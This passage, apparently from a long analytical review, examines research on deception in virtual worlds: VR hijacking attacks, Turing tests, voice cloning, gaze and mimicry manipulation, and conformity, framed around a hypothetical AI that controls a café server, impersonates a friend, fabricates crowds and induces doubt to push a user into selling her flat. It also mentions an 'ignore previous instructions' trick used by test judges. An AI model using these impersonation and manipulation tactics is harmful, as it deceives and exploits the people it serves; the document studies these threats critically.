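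Alice would have to be watching a performance monitor, and know what was normal for that café, to suspect anything from how her device was running. In VRChat, hijacking raised the processor use of the victim's device by 1.7% and its graphics load by 3%. In Roblox, processor use rose by 15.2% and graphics load by 0.6%. The frame rate did not drop noticeably on either platform. The average rise in processor use across all five new attacks was just under 8% in the researchers' detailed results and about 10% in their main text. Without two results from Frame, of 34% and 40%, the average is about 4%. The individual figures are also noisy. One of the spying attacks on Roblox seemed to reduce processor use by 7%, which is hard to explain as an effect of the attack.

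The researchers ran these tests in private or unlisted worlds and used only their own accounts, three per platform, for both attacker and victims. The people checking for signs of an attack knew that one was happening. The tests can therefore show that the platforms allow the deception, but not how often a friend would fall for it. The researchers also did not measure how common malicious worlds are.

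### What the platforms said and changed

Mengascini and colleagues reported their findings to all five platforms. Roblox replied that the attacks did not count as a security vulnerability under its criteria. Meta said the attacks were not a security or privacy problem, because a creator learns nothing they couldn't learn by standing nearby. The other three did not respond.

Meta's answer is partly persuasive for its own platform, Horizon Worlds, where conversation hijacking did not work. But people can usually see who is standing near them, unlike a creator watching through a detached camera. The answer also does not apply to Roblox or VRChat, where the attacker can change what Alice hears as well as listen to it.

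The researchers concluded that the platforms' review of new worlds is too weak to stop such attacks. They had read the public documentation of 14 platforms and found that reviewers seem to look for offensive content, not for harmful behaviour in a world's code. Nobody intervened in the researchers' own worlds. However, for ethical reasons they never made a malicious world public, so none went through a full public review. They took Roblox's reply as a sign that such a world would pass, which seems likely but is untested.

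Since the experiments, Frame has withdrawn general scripting, which ruled out some of the older attacks there. Spatial has stopped hosting 3D worlds for customers without an enterprise account. Meta has introduced a new desktop editor that made several of the attacks easier to build. Mengascini and colleagues do not describe any of these changes as a response to their work.

### A false copy of the headset's interface

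An earlier demonstration, *Inception Attacks*, targeted the headset instead of a single world. A team at the University of Chicago built an app for Meta Quest headsets that imitated the whole interface, including the virtual room where users arrive, the menu and some of the apps. When a user left an app, she seemed to return to the usual room but was in the copy, and everything she opened from there also passed through the attacker's app.

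The team first used this to falsify web pages. They made a bank balance appear as $10 and changed a $1 payment to $5 while the confirmation page still showed $1.

They then hijacked a conversation in VRChat, using a second headset and a laptop as the man in the middle. In their example, one person asks, "Hang out this Friday?" The other answers yes, but the first person hears no. The attacker had to tamper with only one of the two headsets to change what both people heard.

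This is a crude form of alteration in the sense used here, because the team replaced speech with prepared recordings rather than rewriting it as people spoke. The person wearing the compromised headset saw her friend's avatar make movements that the attacker had chosen beforehand. Passing live speech through the laptop added 0.4 to 0.6 seconds in each direction, which is a long pause in a quick exchange between friends. An AI that controlled the platform's server would not need the second headset or the laptop, so it could presumably relay speech faster.

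The team told Meta about the attack and reports that the company acknowledged it positively, but they do not describe any resulting change to the headset. They also sketched a version for headsets without developer mode, but a user could escape it by pressing the home button.

### Twenty-seven people in a false interface

To find out whether people would notice the copy, the Chicago team recruited 27 people aged 20 to 30 from their institution. Three used VR every day, six used it every week, ten had used it several times and eight had never used it. The researchers told them the study was about their experience of VR apps.

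Each participant tried one or two apps, then opened the headset's web browser and rated the apps on a form that asked for their institutional ID. They then tried two more apps and filled in the form again, but this time the interface and the browser were copies. Every participant entered their ID in both the real browser and the fake one.

Only one of the 27 became suspicious before the researchers explained the deception. He used VR daily and said he would probably have investigated if he hadn't been in a study. After the explanation, 14 people, including him, recalled some difference between the two halves. Four remembered that a message asking them to confirm leaving an app had not appeared. Others mentioned a missing list of recent apps, a shorter pointer beam or slow buttons. Three had noticed that the virtual room took longer to load, about 1.5 seconds more than the usual eight or so.

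Apart from the one suspicious user, everyone who noticed a difference attributed it to ordinary VR faults. One expert said he would have assumed the company had "probably" updated the system. Experience did not protect people much, because regular users had seen so many harmless glitches that another one meant little to them.

Press reports give a lower number. *VR headsets can be hacked with an Inception-style attack* (2024), a post from ISPR, a society that studies the sense of presence in virtual places, reports that 10 of the 27 people noticed a glitch when the attack began. IoT World Today's *Researchers Discover Vulnerability in Virtual Reality Systems* gives this result as 37%. The figure of 14 comes from the later version of the paper and counts every difference that people recalled after the explanation. In all the accounts, only one person was suspicious.

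One person in 27 is a low rate, but with so few participants the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in five. Participants may also have been more trusting because the researchers supplied the headset and asked for the ID. However, the 14 who recalled differences did so only after learning of the attack, and hindsight may have helped them. ISPR quotes the security researcher Franzi Roesner, who did not take part in the study, as saying that people's trust in immersive surroundings could make such attacks especially powerful. The study can't confirm this because it had no comparison group using an ordinary screen.

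It also tested only false surroundings, since the copy contained no imitated friend whom a participant might have recognised as fake. An AI with the platform company's access would control the real interface and would not need a copy. It would therefore avoid most of the small errors that the 14 participants remembered. This is a fairly safe inference from the kinds of error they reported.

### Twelve people and a recorded voice

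The Chicago team's second study did involve a conversation. Each of 12 participants put on a headset and entered a beachside cabin in VRChat. After about five minutes, a researcher joined the participant as an avatar and asked four simple questions about VR. The researcher's headset was under attack the whole time. The attacker relayed the researcher's live voice for the first two questions and played recordings of the same researcher asking the last two.

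The participants formed three groups of four. The first group had a lot of VR experience and the second had less. The third also had less experience, but its members talked to the researcher every day and knew the researcher's voice and habits.

Two participants, both in the third group, became suspicious. One asked the researcher to clarify a question and got no answer, because the attacker had no suitable recording. She said it felt like "a one-sided conversation." The other thought one of the recorded remarks was too generic and indifferent.

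The evidence that familiarity protects people is only suggestive, because the numbers are very small. If familiarity made no difference, the two suspicious people could have been any two of the 12, and the chance that both belonged to the third group would be 4/12 × 3/11 = 1/11, or about 9%.

The reasons the two people gave weaken it further. Anyone who asked for clarification would also have received no reply, whether or not they knew the researcher. Only the second person's complaint, that the researcher seemed indifferent, depends on knowing how the researcher usually talks.

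The groups differed more in what people noticed without becoming suspicious. The other two members of the third group remarked that the sound was slightly better in the second half (the recordings came from a quieter room). Nobody in the first two groups mentioned any fault. So all four people who knew the researcher noticed something, and none of the eight others did. If any four of the 12 had been equally likely to notice, the chance of this pattern would be 1 in 495. But one would choose this way of counting after seeing the results, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. People may also feel freer to criticise a conversation with someone they see every day. Larger experiments are needed to test whether familiarity helps people notice faults.

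Unlike the recordings, an AI could have answered the request for clarification, which would have removed the first person's reason for suspicion. It is harder to guess whether an AI could have satisfied the second person, because it would have needed to know how the researcher treats a colleague. The study doesn't show this, because the researcher asked set questions that left little room for personality. It also didn't test an imitated voice, since the researcher spoke every word the participants heard, or a deception kept up for weeks, as replacing Ben would require.

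### False objects and displaced hands

For *Illusion Worlds*, Lee, Heo and colleagues (2025) built a VRChat world that deceived visitors with false objects, and tested it on 30 people. One trick placed a malicious button where a harmless one seemed to be, and 25 people noticed no difference. Another used an invisible object to block people from pressing things, and 26 noticed no change. Nobody noticed a transparent layer that covered a keypad and recorded what they typed. Nobody could tell a malicious QR code on an avatar from a harmless one.

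Mengascini and colleagues had no outside participants. These results partly fill that gap by showing that ordinary visitors can miss what a world creator has done. The two perfect scores are less surprising given that people can't see a transparent layer or read a QR code by eye. Alice would have much more evidence for judging whether a friend is real, such as the friend's voice and opinions.

In mixed reality, a headset adds virtual objects to a view of the user's real surroundings. *Is It Real?* (2026) classifies 29 attack scenarios from three workshops. In every one, the attacker either adds a virtual object that the user takes for a physical one, or changes how a real object looks. Adding Clara to the café and altering Ben are similar to these two methods, except that Alice already knows that everything she sees in the café is computer-generated. She just doesn't know who is behind it.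 The scenarios were ideas for attacks, so their number doesn't measure how often such attacks would succeed.

In *False Reality*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved an avatar's hand without altering any software. They aimed ultrasound at the motion sensor in a user's handheld controller, which made it register movements the user had not made. This worked in 70 of 80 attempts on four headsets, and from up to about 2.5 metres away. In another 15 trials, in which the user's movements steered a robotic arm, the attack pushed the end of the arm off course by an average of 63 centimetres.

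In a separate experiment, the researchers used software instead of ultrasound to test how noticeable such changes are. Ten volunteers watched their virtual hands drift away from their real ones, and only two noticed before the gap reached 9 centimetres. The volunteers knew to report anything odd, so people who were not on alert might have missed larger shifts. But the 63-centimetre displacement in the robot trials was seven times as large, so the two results together don't show that people overlook displacements of that size.

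The volunteers were also judging their own hands, which they could feel. Alice can't feel where Ben's hand is, so she would probably accept a much larger error in his. The false movement enters the system before Ben's headset encrypts or signs anything, so even with trustworthy headsets and a perfectly secure connection, Alice could still see a gesture that Ben never made.

However, the attacker would need a loudspeaker close to Ben and could not use it to change his words or identity. An AI that already controlled the café's server would not need the loudspeaker.

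## Experiments on telling people from imitations

In the attacks on existing platforms, a person chose the words. An AI that replaced Ben would have to choose the words itself and say them in his voice to a friend who has known him for years. The easiest version of this task is to pass as human without imitating a particular person.

### Strangers in text

The usual experiment for telling people from imitations is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then says which is the person. The machine passes if judges do no better than guessing.

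*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, had passed the test. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives a fuller account of two five-minute experiments, one with 126 psychology students and the other with 158 people from the recruitment platform Prolific. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and typically exchanged about eight messages in each. The researchers gave some models only an explanation of the game and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. They gave others the same instructions and a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later ran a 15-minute version with 205 more people from Prolific, using GPT-5 because OpenAI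 had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

| Program | Instructions | Time limit | Games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
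| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 15 minutes | 17% |

A program exactly as convincing as a person would score 50%, so judges found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the real people. This can happen because judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a program can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human participants might have done as well if they too had been told to play an introvert who uses slang.

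The persona made a large difference. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego press release about the work, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. This would not limit a controller for long, because it could use one good set of instructions for every Clara it invented.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) asked a more recent model, ChatGPT 5.2, to write its own instructions, then tested it in Finnish. They expected it to fail, partly because models learn from much less Finnish than English and partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written standard. Of 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided.

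Extra time doesn't seem to help judges much, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but everyone was judging one pair of partners while answering another judge's questions, and the judges asked only about five questions each. Only 33 judges reached a decision, so the true rate of correct answers among such judges could plausibly be as high as two-thirds. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was so that it could match the length, which removed one possible clue.

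In Jones and Bergen's experiments, LLaMa is the only modern model that was tested with people from Prolific in both five-minute and 15-minute games using the same persona. Judges took it for the human in 65% of the shorter games and 56% of the longer ones. The drop could easily be due to chance, but it could also be the start of a decline that a longer test would reveal.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. In a New Zealand laboratory, with no time limit, 36 of 37 judges identified the machine, taking 14 minutes on average. In a separate game, modelled on one that Turing described, men pretended to be women, and only 16 of 37 judges detected them.

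Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers' models passed. Their data don't support this strongly, since judges who took longer were not significantly more accurate (though unsure judges may take longer, which could hide a benefit of extra time). Jones and Bergen's judges also had 15 minutes, slightly more than the New Zealand average, and still failed. The program is the more likely explanation, because Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than any of the models that passed, and told it to write formally while making frequent human mistakes.

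### What judges listened for

Most judges ask questions that do little to help them tell people from programs. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the most common approach was small talk, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Models are trained on many written accounts of experiences such as being in love. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried a known trick, such as telling the program to ignore its previous instructions. Few judges did this, and those who did may have been more accurate because they were better at the game.

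The trick might not work in the café anyway, because the controller could remove a suspicious command before the model received it.

In the Finnish experiment, judges often took colloquial language as a sign of a human author. They gave this reason for 23 judgements, of which two were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen note that language had been the most reliable clue in earlier experiments, where human outsiders tried to pass as members of a group. Human impostors tend to get the local way of speaking slightly wrong, but the model got it right, which judges believed no machine could do.

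In Jones and Bergen's experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots nor age predicted how accurately people told humans from AI. In the UC San Diego release, Jones advises people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human. This applies directly to Clara, at least in text.

### Sounding human and sounding like Ben

The café adds voices. Clara's voice only has to sound human, but an imitation of Ben's also has to sound like him.

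Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested these two qualities separately. They used a commercial tool from ElevenLabs to copy the voices of 220 people in the United States from only two short recordings of each speaker.

To test likeness, researchers played pairs of voice clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When both clips came from the same real person, the median listener said yes every time. When one clip was real and the other was that person's clone, the median listener said yes 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the median listener said yes 11% of the time, so listeners weren't just saying yes to every pair.

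The researchers played single clips to another 300 listeners and asked whether each voice was real or AI. The listeners identified 60.8% of the clones as AI, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The first group's situation was closer to Alice's in that nobody had told them any of the voices might be artificial. But they had never met the speakers, and the clips lasted about five seconds on average. Alice has heard Ben laugh, complain and lose his temper, so she has far more to compare a clone with.

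Listeners in the second group did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. The advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that it would work against an AI, because the words in the unscripted clones came from real people answering questions, and a language model would have to make up its own.

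In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used the same company's tool to clone voices from about four minutes of speech each. Their 50 British listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, the figures were 70% and 72%. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from both the real and cloned recordings, so listeners lacked some clues they might have had in conversation.

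The tool was worse at inventing voices. When Lavan and colleagues asked it for a voice of a certain age, sex and accent, without a real speaker to copy, listeners called the results human only about 40% of the time. A controller could avoid this weakness by giving Clara the voice of a real person Alice has never met.

Neither experiment used listeners who knew the speakers. Lavan and colleagues mention earlier work on clones of familiar voices, in which how favourably people rated a clone's character depended on how closely it resembled the real voice. This suggests that people who know a speaker notice differences in likeness, but it doesn't measure how often they would recognise a fake.

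Barrington and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on faces. People did no better than chance at telling real still portraits from imitations and, in some studies, only slightly better than chance with videos of people talking. But with videos of political speeches, viewers were right at least 80% of the time. Most viewers were familiar with the politicians, which may have helped.

These results don't transfer easily to a virtual world. A forged video can have errors around the mouth or eyes because the forger has to imitate a filmed face, but an avatar doesn't have one. The viewers were also watching recordings, which they couldn't interact with. An imitation in the café would have to nod at the right moment and stop talking when Alice interrupts, and none of these experiments tested that.

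### One particular person

Many systems already imitate some aspect of a real individual. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) lists programs that predict a particular chess player's moves, a Supreme Court justice's decisions or how a user would phrase an email. The paper also proposes several ways to describe the aims of an imitation's makers, which are useful for working out what replacing Ben would require.

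Fidelity is how accurately the imitation reproduces the features it copies. Specificity is how well those features distinguish the person from everyone else. An imitation that loves coffee may be faithful to Ben, but it isn't very specific. Completeness is how much of the person the imitation covers, so a perfect copy of Ben's voice that lacked his opinions would be very incomplete. Adaptability is whether the imitation changes over time. The real Ben will change jobs and tire of old jokes, so an imitation that stayed as he was in the first year would start to seem odd.

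In 2024, Park and colleagues built programs to stand in for people they had interviewed. Olteanu and colleagues list this work among projects that use simulated people for research, and describe it as simulating the attitudes and behaviour of 1,052 real individuals. Copying somebody's attitudes is part of replacing them, but a program could answer a questionnaire as Ben would and still be nothing like him in conversation. A controller would have better material than interviews, because it could record years of Ben talking to Alice.

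*Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely models reproduce what real people write next in conversations with a chatbot. The researchers gave nine models the user's first message and the chatbot's reply, then had them write the user's next message or predict that the user would stop. They compared the results with the real messages on 21 measures, including length, politeness, grammar and meaning.

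The match was weak with every model, even with the best of the 46 prompts analysed. Models did better with people whose style already resembled the model's. If that also holds for friends, Ben would be easier to imitate the closer his style was to the model's.

The models were worst at ending conversations when real users would. About 62% of the real users left after the first reply, but the models carried on between 87% and 99% of the time, and all nine predicted the endings less accurately than a coin toss would have. An imitation of Ben with this fault would tend to stay after the real Ben would have gone home, but a controller could easily correct this because it knows what time Ben usually leaves.

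Twelve of the researchers tried the same task and did no better than the models, except on grammar and on predicting when the conversation would end. It is hard to predict what a stranger will write next from one message. The models were also older, publicly released ones, and they had no history of the person to work from. The results therefore don't show that machines can't imitate individuals.

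The standard was also stricter than Alice's would be. Ivey and colleagues knew what each user had really written, but Alice doesn't know what Ben would have said this Thursday, so an imitation of Ben only has to say something he might have said. Imitating Ben is still harder than passing as Clara, who can say anything a pleasant woman in a café might say.

None of these experiments asked people to judge an imitation of a friend. That case is the closest to replacement, so its absence is the most serious gap in the evidence.

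Jones and Bergen's student participants, who could ask about campus slang or where to eat lunch, were better at telling people from AI than the participants from Prolific. LLaMa with a persona fooled the students in 45% of games and the Prolific participants in 65%. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 69% and 76%, so even the students chose it over a fellow student in most games. Shared background may have helped the students, but it may not explain their advantage, because they did better with nearly every kind of question, including ones that had nothing to do with the campus.

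Like the small conversation study in *Inception Attacks*, the students' scores fit the idea that familiarity helps, without saying how much.

Some kinds of knowledge are probably more useful than others for exposing an imitation. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which the model could give the facts and use the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The imitation of Ben could have a similar weakness about anything the friends did outside the virtual world. If they once got lost in Lisbon and have never mentioned it in the café, the controller has no record of it. Asking about Lisbon would be a good test, but like the memorised table of numbers, it fails if the controller can relay the question to the real Ben.

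### Real people taken for machines

When a Turing test makes the judge choose between a person and a program, choosing the program means rejecting the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so they rejected the real person equally often. Because the test forced them to reject one of the two, this doesn't mean that they would call 73% of people fake if they met them one at a time.

The voice experiments presented voices one at a time. Barrington and colleagues' listeners called 32.6% of the real voices artificial. In Lavan and colleagues' experiments, the rate depended on which fakes were mixed in with the real voices. Listeners called 19% of the real recordings artificial when the fakes were unconvincing invented voices, 38% of the same recordings when the fakes were good clones, and 28% when both kinds of fake were included.

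Good imitations can therefore make real people seem less real. If the café filled up with convincing imitations and Alice began to suspect it, she might doubt that Ben was real even on evenings when he was there.

False accusations matter most when fakes are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that Alice meets 1,000 people in virtual worlds and 5% of them are fake, so she meets 50 fakes and 950 real people. She is a good judge who catches 80% of the fakes, but she also wrongly accuses 20% of the real people. She therefore accuses 40 fakes and 190 real people, so only about 17% of her 230 accusations are right.

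This happens because there are 19 times as many real people as fakes, so even a modest error rate among real people produces more false accusations than there are fakes. Alice is also a better judge than the people in the experiments. With the rates from Barrington and colleagues' listeners, she would catch about 30 fakes and accuse about 310 real people, so only 9% of her accusations would be right.

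Her judgement is still useful. Only 10 of the 770 people she doesn't accuse are fake, so the chance that one of them is fake falls from 5% to 1.3%. For someone she accuses, the chance rises to 17%, which is enough to justify a phone call but not ending a friendship.

She could test the 230 suspects again. If her mistakes on the second test were unrelated to those on the first, 32 fakes and 38 real people would fail both, so 46% of her remaining suspicions would be right. But the mistakes probably are related, because a real person with a flat voice and a bad microphone will sound just as artificial the second time.

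A controller could also cause false accusations on purpose. It could make the real Ben's voice slightly metallic for a few weeks, wait for Alice to become suspicious, and then send her a clear-sounding imitation, which she would be relieved to accept as the real Ben.

### From a few minutes to several years

Laboratory judges have a big advantage over Alice because they know what to look for. The judge in a Turing test knows that exactly one of the two partners is a machine, and can compare the two. Alice has only one Ben and no particular reason to doubt him. Barrington and colleagues warn that people outside the laboratory may pay less attention to a voice and be easier to fool. So if alerted judges can't detect an imitation in 15 minutes, an unsuspecting friend probably won't detect an equally good one in that time either, unless knowing the person makes up for not being alerted.

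But a replacement has to last much longer than 15 minutes, which gives Alice more chances to notice a mistake. Suppose the imitation has a 1% chance each Thursday of making a mistake that Alice recognises as proof that it isn't Ben. Its chance of lasting five years, or 260 Thursdays, is then 0.99^260, which is about 7%. If the chance of such a mistake is 0.1% each Thursday, the imitation has a 77% chance of lasting all five years.

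The outcome therefore depends on whether the weekly risk is nearer 1% or 0.1%, and an experiment with 36 judges, like the Finnish one, is too small to distinguish the two. To be reasonably sure that the risk was below 0.1%, researchers would need to observe about 3,000 evenings without a detection.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same every week. It would probably be highest at the start, when Alice's memories of the real Ben are fresh and the imitation has had little practice. Over time, the controller could learn which remarks make her hesitate. Alice's idea of Ben would also change. After three years, most of her recent memories of him would be of the imitation, so she would largely be comparing the imitation with itself.

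False alarms also add up. If Alice tested Ben every Thursday with the 20% error rate from the example, she would wrongly accuse the real Ben about ten times a year. She would have to stop testing him or learn to ignore the results long before five years had passed.

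## Experiments on altered people and invented crowds

Imitating Ben for five years is risky, and a controller whose only goal is to get Alice to sell her flat may not need to do it. It can leave Ben at the table and change how he comes across, or it can fill the café with invented people who all say she should sell. Psychologists began testing the first method in virtual worlds more than 20 years ago. They have studied group pressure, which the second method relies on, for much longer, and other researchers have since extended that work to robots and language models.

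### A speaker who looks at everyone at once

In *Transformed Social Interaction*, Bailenson, Beall and colleagues (2004) use the title phrase to mean deliberately changing how a person comes across in a virtual world, if necessary differently for each viewer. Their main example is a leader who wants to win over a group. Her avatar could borrow some of each member's facial features, or seem to look at her shoes while she studied someone's reactions. Advisers visible only to her could stand beside her and comment on the audience. The researchers thought a program that could produce believable gestures might be many years away, so they suggested giving each listener a human assistant who would supply the leader's gestures for that listener alone.

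Some of the first experiments tested eye contact. In a physical room, a speaker who looks at Alice 70% of the time can look at Ben at most 30% of the time, but in a virtual world the speaker can seem to look at both of them all the time.

In *Non-Zero-Sum Gaze in Immersive Virtual Environments*, Beall, Bailenson and colleagues tried this on 54 people in 27 groups. Each group's two listeners and an experimenter put on headsets in separate rooms and met at a virtual conference table, where the experimenter read two passages aloud as persuasively as possible. In nine groups, the listeners saw the experimenter's real head movements. In another nine, each listener saw the experimenter looking straight at him or her the whole time. In the last nine, the experimenter seemed to look at neither listener. The experimenters didn't know which version their listeners were seeing.

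None of the listeners detected the change. Under constant gaze, each of them saw a speaker who never looked at the other listener, yet they later estimated that the other listener had received some of the speaker's attention. Even so, the listeners' preference for facing the speaker over facing each other was strongest under constant gaze. This result is a little less secure than it looks, because the analysis seems to have counted the listeners individually, although both members of a pair heard the same live reading.

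Constant gaze had no clear effect on how much the listeners agreed with the passages or remembered them. *Transformed social interaction, augmented gaze, and social influence in immersive virtual environments* (Bailenson, Beall and colleagues, 2005) reports an effect on agreement from a later experiment, but only for women. Bailenson's *Transformed Social Interaction in Collaborative Virtual Environments* then summarizes three gaze projects, including the one by Beall and colleagues, as showing that constant gaze makes a speaker more persuasive, especially to women. That is more than Beall and colleagues' results support. There is better evidence that people fail to notice the false gaze and respond to it by looking back.

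A controller could use this on Ben without knowing anything about his character. If he spends the evening watching the bar, Alice can still see him paying close attention to her. She might detect the deception by phoning another guest. If each of them remembers Ben looking at her for most of the evening, at least one of them saw a false Ben. But listeners in the experiment judged the speaker's gaze so poorly that Alice's and the other guest's memories might not settle the matter.

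### Copying the listener's movements

People unconsciously copy each other's postures and gestures, and psychologists have long believed that being copied makes us like the other person more. A computer can copy someone very precisely by recording their head movements and playing them back on an avatar a few seconds later.

In *Digital Chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2005) had a computer-controlled character present an argument to students in virtual reality. The character copied the head movements of half the students after a four-second delay and showed the rest a replay of another student's movements. The students it copied found it more persuasive and rated it more favourably.

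According to The Psychologist, 69 students took part and eight noticed the copying. Bailenson calls such detection rare, but the character copied only about half of the students, so roughly a quarter of those who could have noticed did. The experiment suggests that copying can make a program more persuasive, which is useful to a controller. It doesn't test the alteration of a real person like Ben, because the students knew that the speaker was a program.

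The effect on liking has not replicated well. Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, had people take turns describing photographs with life-sized characters on a projector screen. In the first study, the 50 people who hadn't noticed the copying rated their rapport with the copying character at 0.69 out of 1, compared with 0.63 for a character that didn't copy. Copying did not significantly affect trust, how similar the character seemed or how smoothly the conversation went.

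For the second study, Hale and Hamilton published their plan in advance and tested 40 people, enough for a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first study's. The rapport ratings for copying and non-copying characters differed by only one or two hundredths. The characters also gave advice in a virtual maze, the part of the experiment closest to the controller's goal with Alice. People followed advice from both kinds of character about 63% of the time. Hale and Hamilton concluded that their first result may have been a false positive.

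They also describe mixed results from other researchers. Verberne and colleagues used Bailenson and Yee's method with two avatars and found that copying increased liking and trust for only one of them. The direction of the copying may matter too. *The Reverse-Chameleon Effect* tested a virtual human that copied people after two seconds and found that mirror-image copying improved people's reactions, while copying with the same side of the body made them worse. In *Using mimicry of body movements by a virtual agent*, people with and without schizophrenia felt more comfortable with a copying character on one question out of three. With this many variations and measures, some results will be positive by chance, so a controller shouldn't count on copying to win Alice over.

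It would also risk exposure. Hale and Hamilton's participants had no hint that a character might copy them, yet 11 of 36 noticed when the delay was one second. With a three-second delay, one of 26 noticed in the first study and eight of 48 in the second, where each person met two copying characters instead of one. Together, that is about 12% at three seconds. At that rate, about 120 of 1,000 visitors might notice within a few minutes, and any of them could warn people outside the virtual world. The researchers excluded everyone who noticed from their results on rapport and trust, but a controller would still have to deal with the visitors who noticed.

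Copying may be more useful for making a program seem alive. In a pilot for the 2004 paper, Bailenson and colleagues asked each of 41 students to judge which of two silent avatars was human. One showed another student's real head movements, and the other copied the judge's own movements after a delay. The judges knew this and could test the avatars by moving their heads, but they picked the human only 66% of the time. They found it harder when the delay was longer than one second.

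In *Detecting digital chameleons* (2008), Bailenson, Yee and colleagues then restricted the movements to a single direction. People now did significantly worse than chance, tending to mistake their own delayed movements for those of a real person. This may be because a copy always reacts to the person it copies, whereas a real person may be busy with something else. Alice should therefore not treat an avatar's response to a tilt of her head as evidence that a person controls it.

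Chatbots can also copy a user's language. UX Magazine's *Your users know it's a machine* describes three experiments in which this worked with most users but went badly with about a third, and personality data didn't predict which ones. A controller that meets Alice every week could learn by trial and error whether it works with her.

### A candidate with the voter's features

The largest of these experiments used still pictures. For *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence* (2008), Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues subtly blended voters' faces into portraits of politicians. They ran three studies over three years with more than 1,000 voters in the United States, and found that people based their choices partly on how much a candidate looked like them. Stanford University reports that none of the people swayed by the altered pictures could tell that the pictures were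 blends.

The same account limits the effect to voters who didn't know the candidates very well or didn't fully share their party or positions. The politicians included George Bush and John Kerry, whom most voters knew well. Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them* treats the findings as evidence that appearance can have only a small influence on an election.

If this carries over to virtual worlds, the method suits Clara better than Ben, because Alice already knows what Ben and his avatar look like but has never seen Clara. The server could show each guest a different Clara, blended with a little of that guest's own face. To do so, it would need a picture of the guest, and a headset covers half the face. Blending Clara with Alice's avatar would be easier, but these studies used photographs of the voters themselves, so they don't show whether people are drawn to faces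 that resemble their avatars.

An AI that controls Alice's headset and its handheld units could also influence her through touch. In *Persuasive Vibrations*, participants at a virtual meeting listened to two computer-controlled speakers and found one more persuasive when vibrations accompanied that speaker's words.

### Pressure from the next table

Clara could also bring friends. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch put one participant in a room with seven to nine people who were secretly working for him, and asked everyone to judge the lengths of lines. In some rounds, all the others answered first and gave the same obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with them about a third of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a paper mainly about conformity among language models, notes that the pressure weakened easily when a single ally gave the right answer. In a 1990 version,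 public conformity was 58% when the others belonged to the participant's own group and 8% when they didn't.

Unlike Asch's participants, Alice can't see the right answer when she asks whether she should sell her flat. Her question is closer to the one in an older experiment by Muzafer Sherif. *Social Conformity in Immersive Virtual Environments* describes how Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a spot of light had moved, although the movement was an illusion. Their answers varied widely when they were alone, but converged when they answered aloud in groups of three.

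People may conform because they want to fit in, or because they take other people's agreement as evidence. The second reason is often sensible. Suppose Alice thinks selling and keeping the flat are equally likely to be right. Six strangers, who each judge such questions correctly 60% of the time, all tell her to sell. If they reached their opinions independently, the odds that selling is right are 0.6^6 to 0.4^6, or about 11 to 1, which is a probability of about 92%. If the controller poses as all six, as in a Sybil attack, Alice has only one opinion, and the probability is 60% at best. If the controller would have told her to sell whatever the facts were, she has learned nothing and the probability is still 50%.

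*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews several attempts to reproduce group pressure with machines. Brandstetter and colleagues repeated Asch's experiment with robots and found no significant conformity, but Salomons and colleagues did find conformity using a different task. In another experiment, children conformed to a group of robots while adults tended to resist.

Language models can argue with people, which the robots in Asch-style experiments didn't have to do. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people discussed social issues with either one AI agent or several, which agreed or disagreed with them. People who talked to several agents felt more social pressure, and their opinions moved further towards the agents' position. Several agents may also have offered more arguments than one, so social pressure may not explain the whole difference.

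The 2025 paper also tested a subtler method than a unanimous panel. A second AI agent joined the participant as a fellow listener and let itself be persuaded during the conversation. In the café, Clara could at first say that Alice should keep the flat, then gradually start to favour selling. Seeing someone who shared her doubts become convinced might influence Alice more than hearing from six strangers who had agreed all along.

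### Does it matter if people know?

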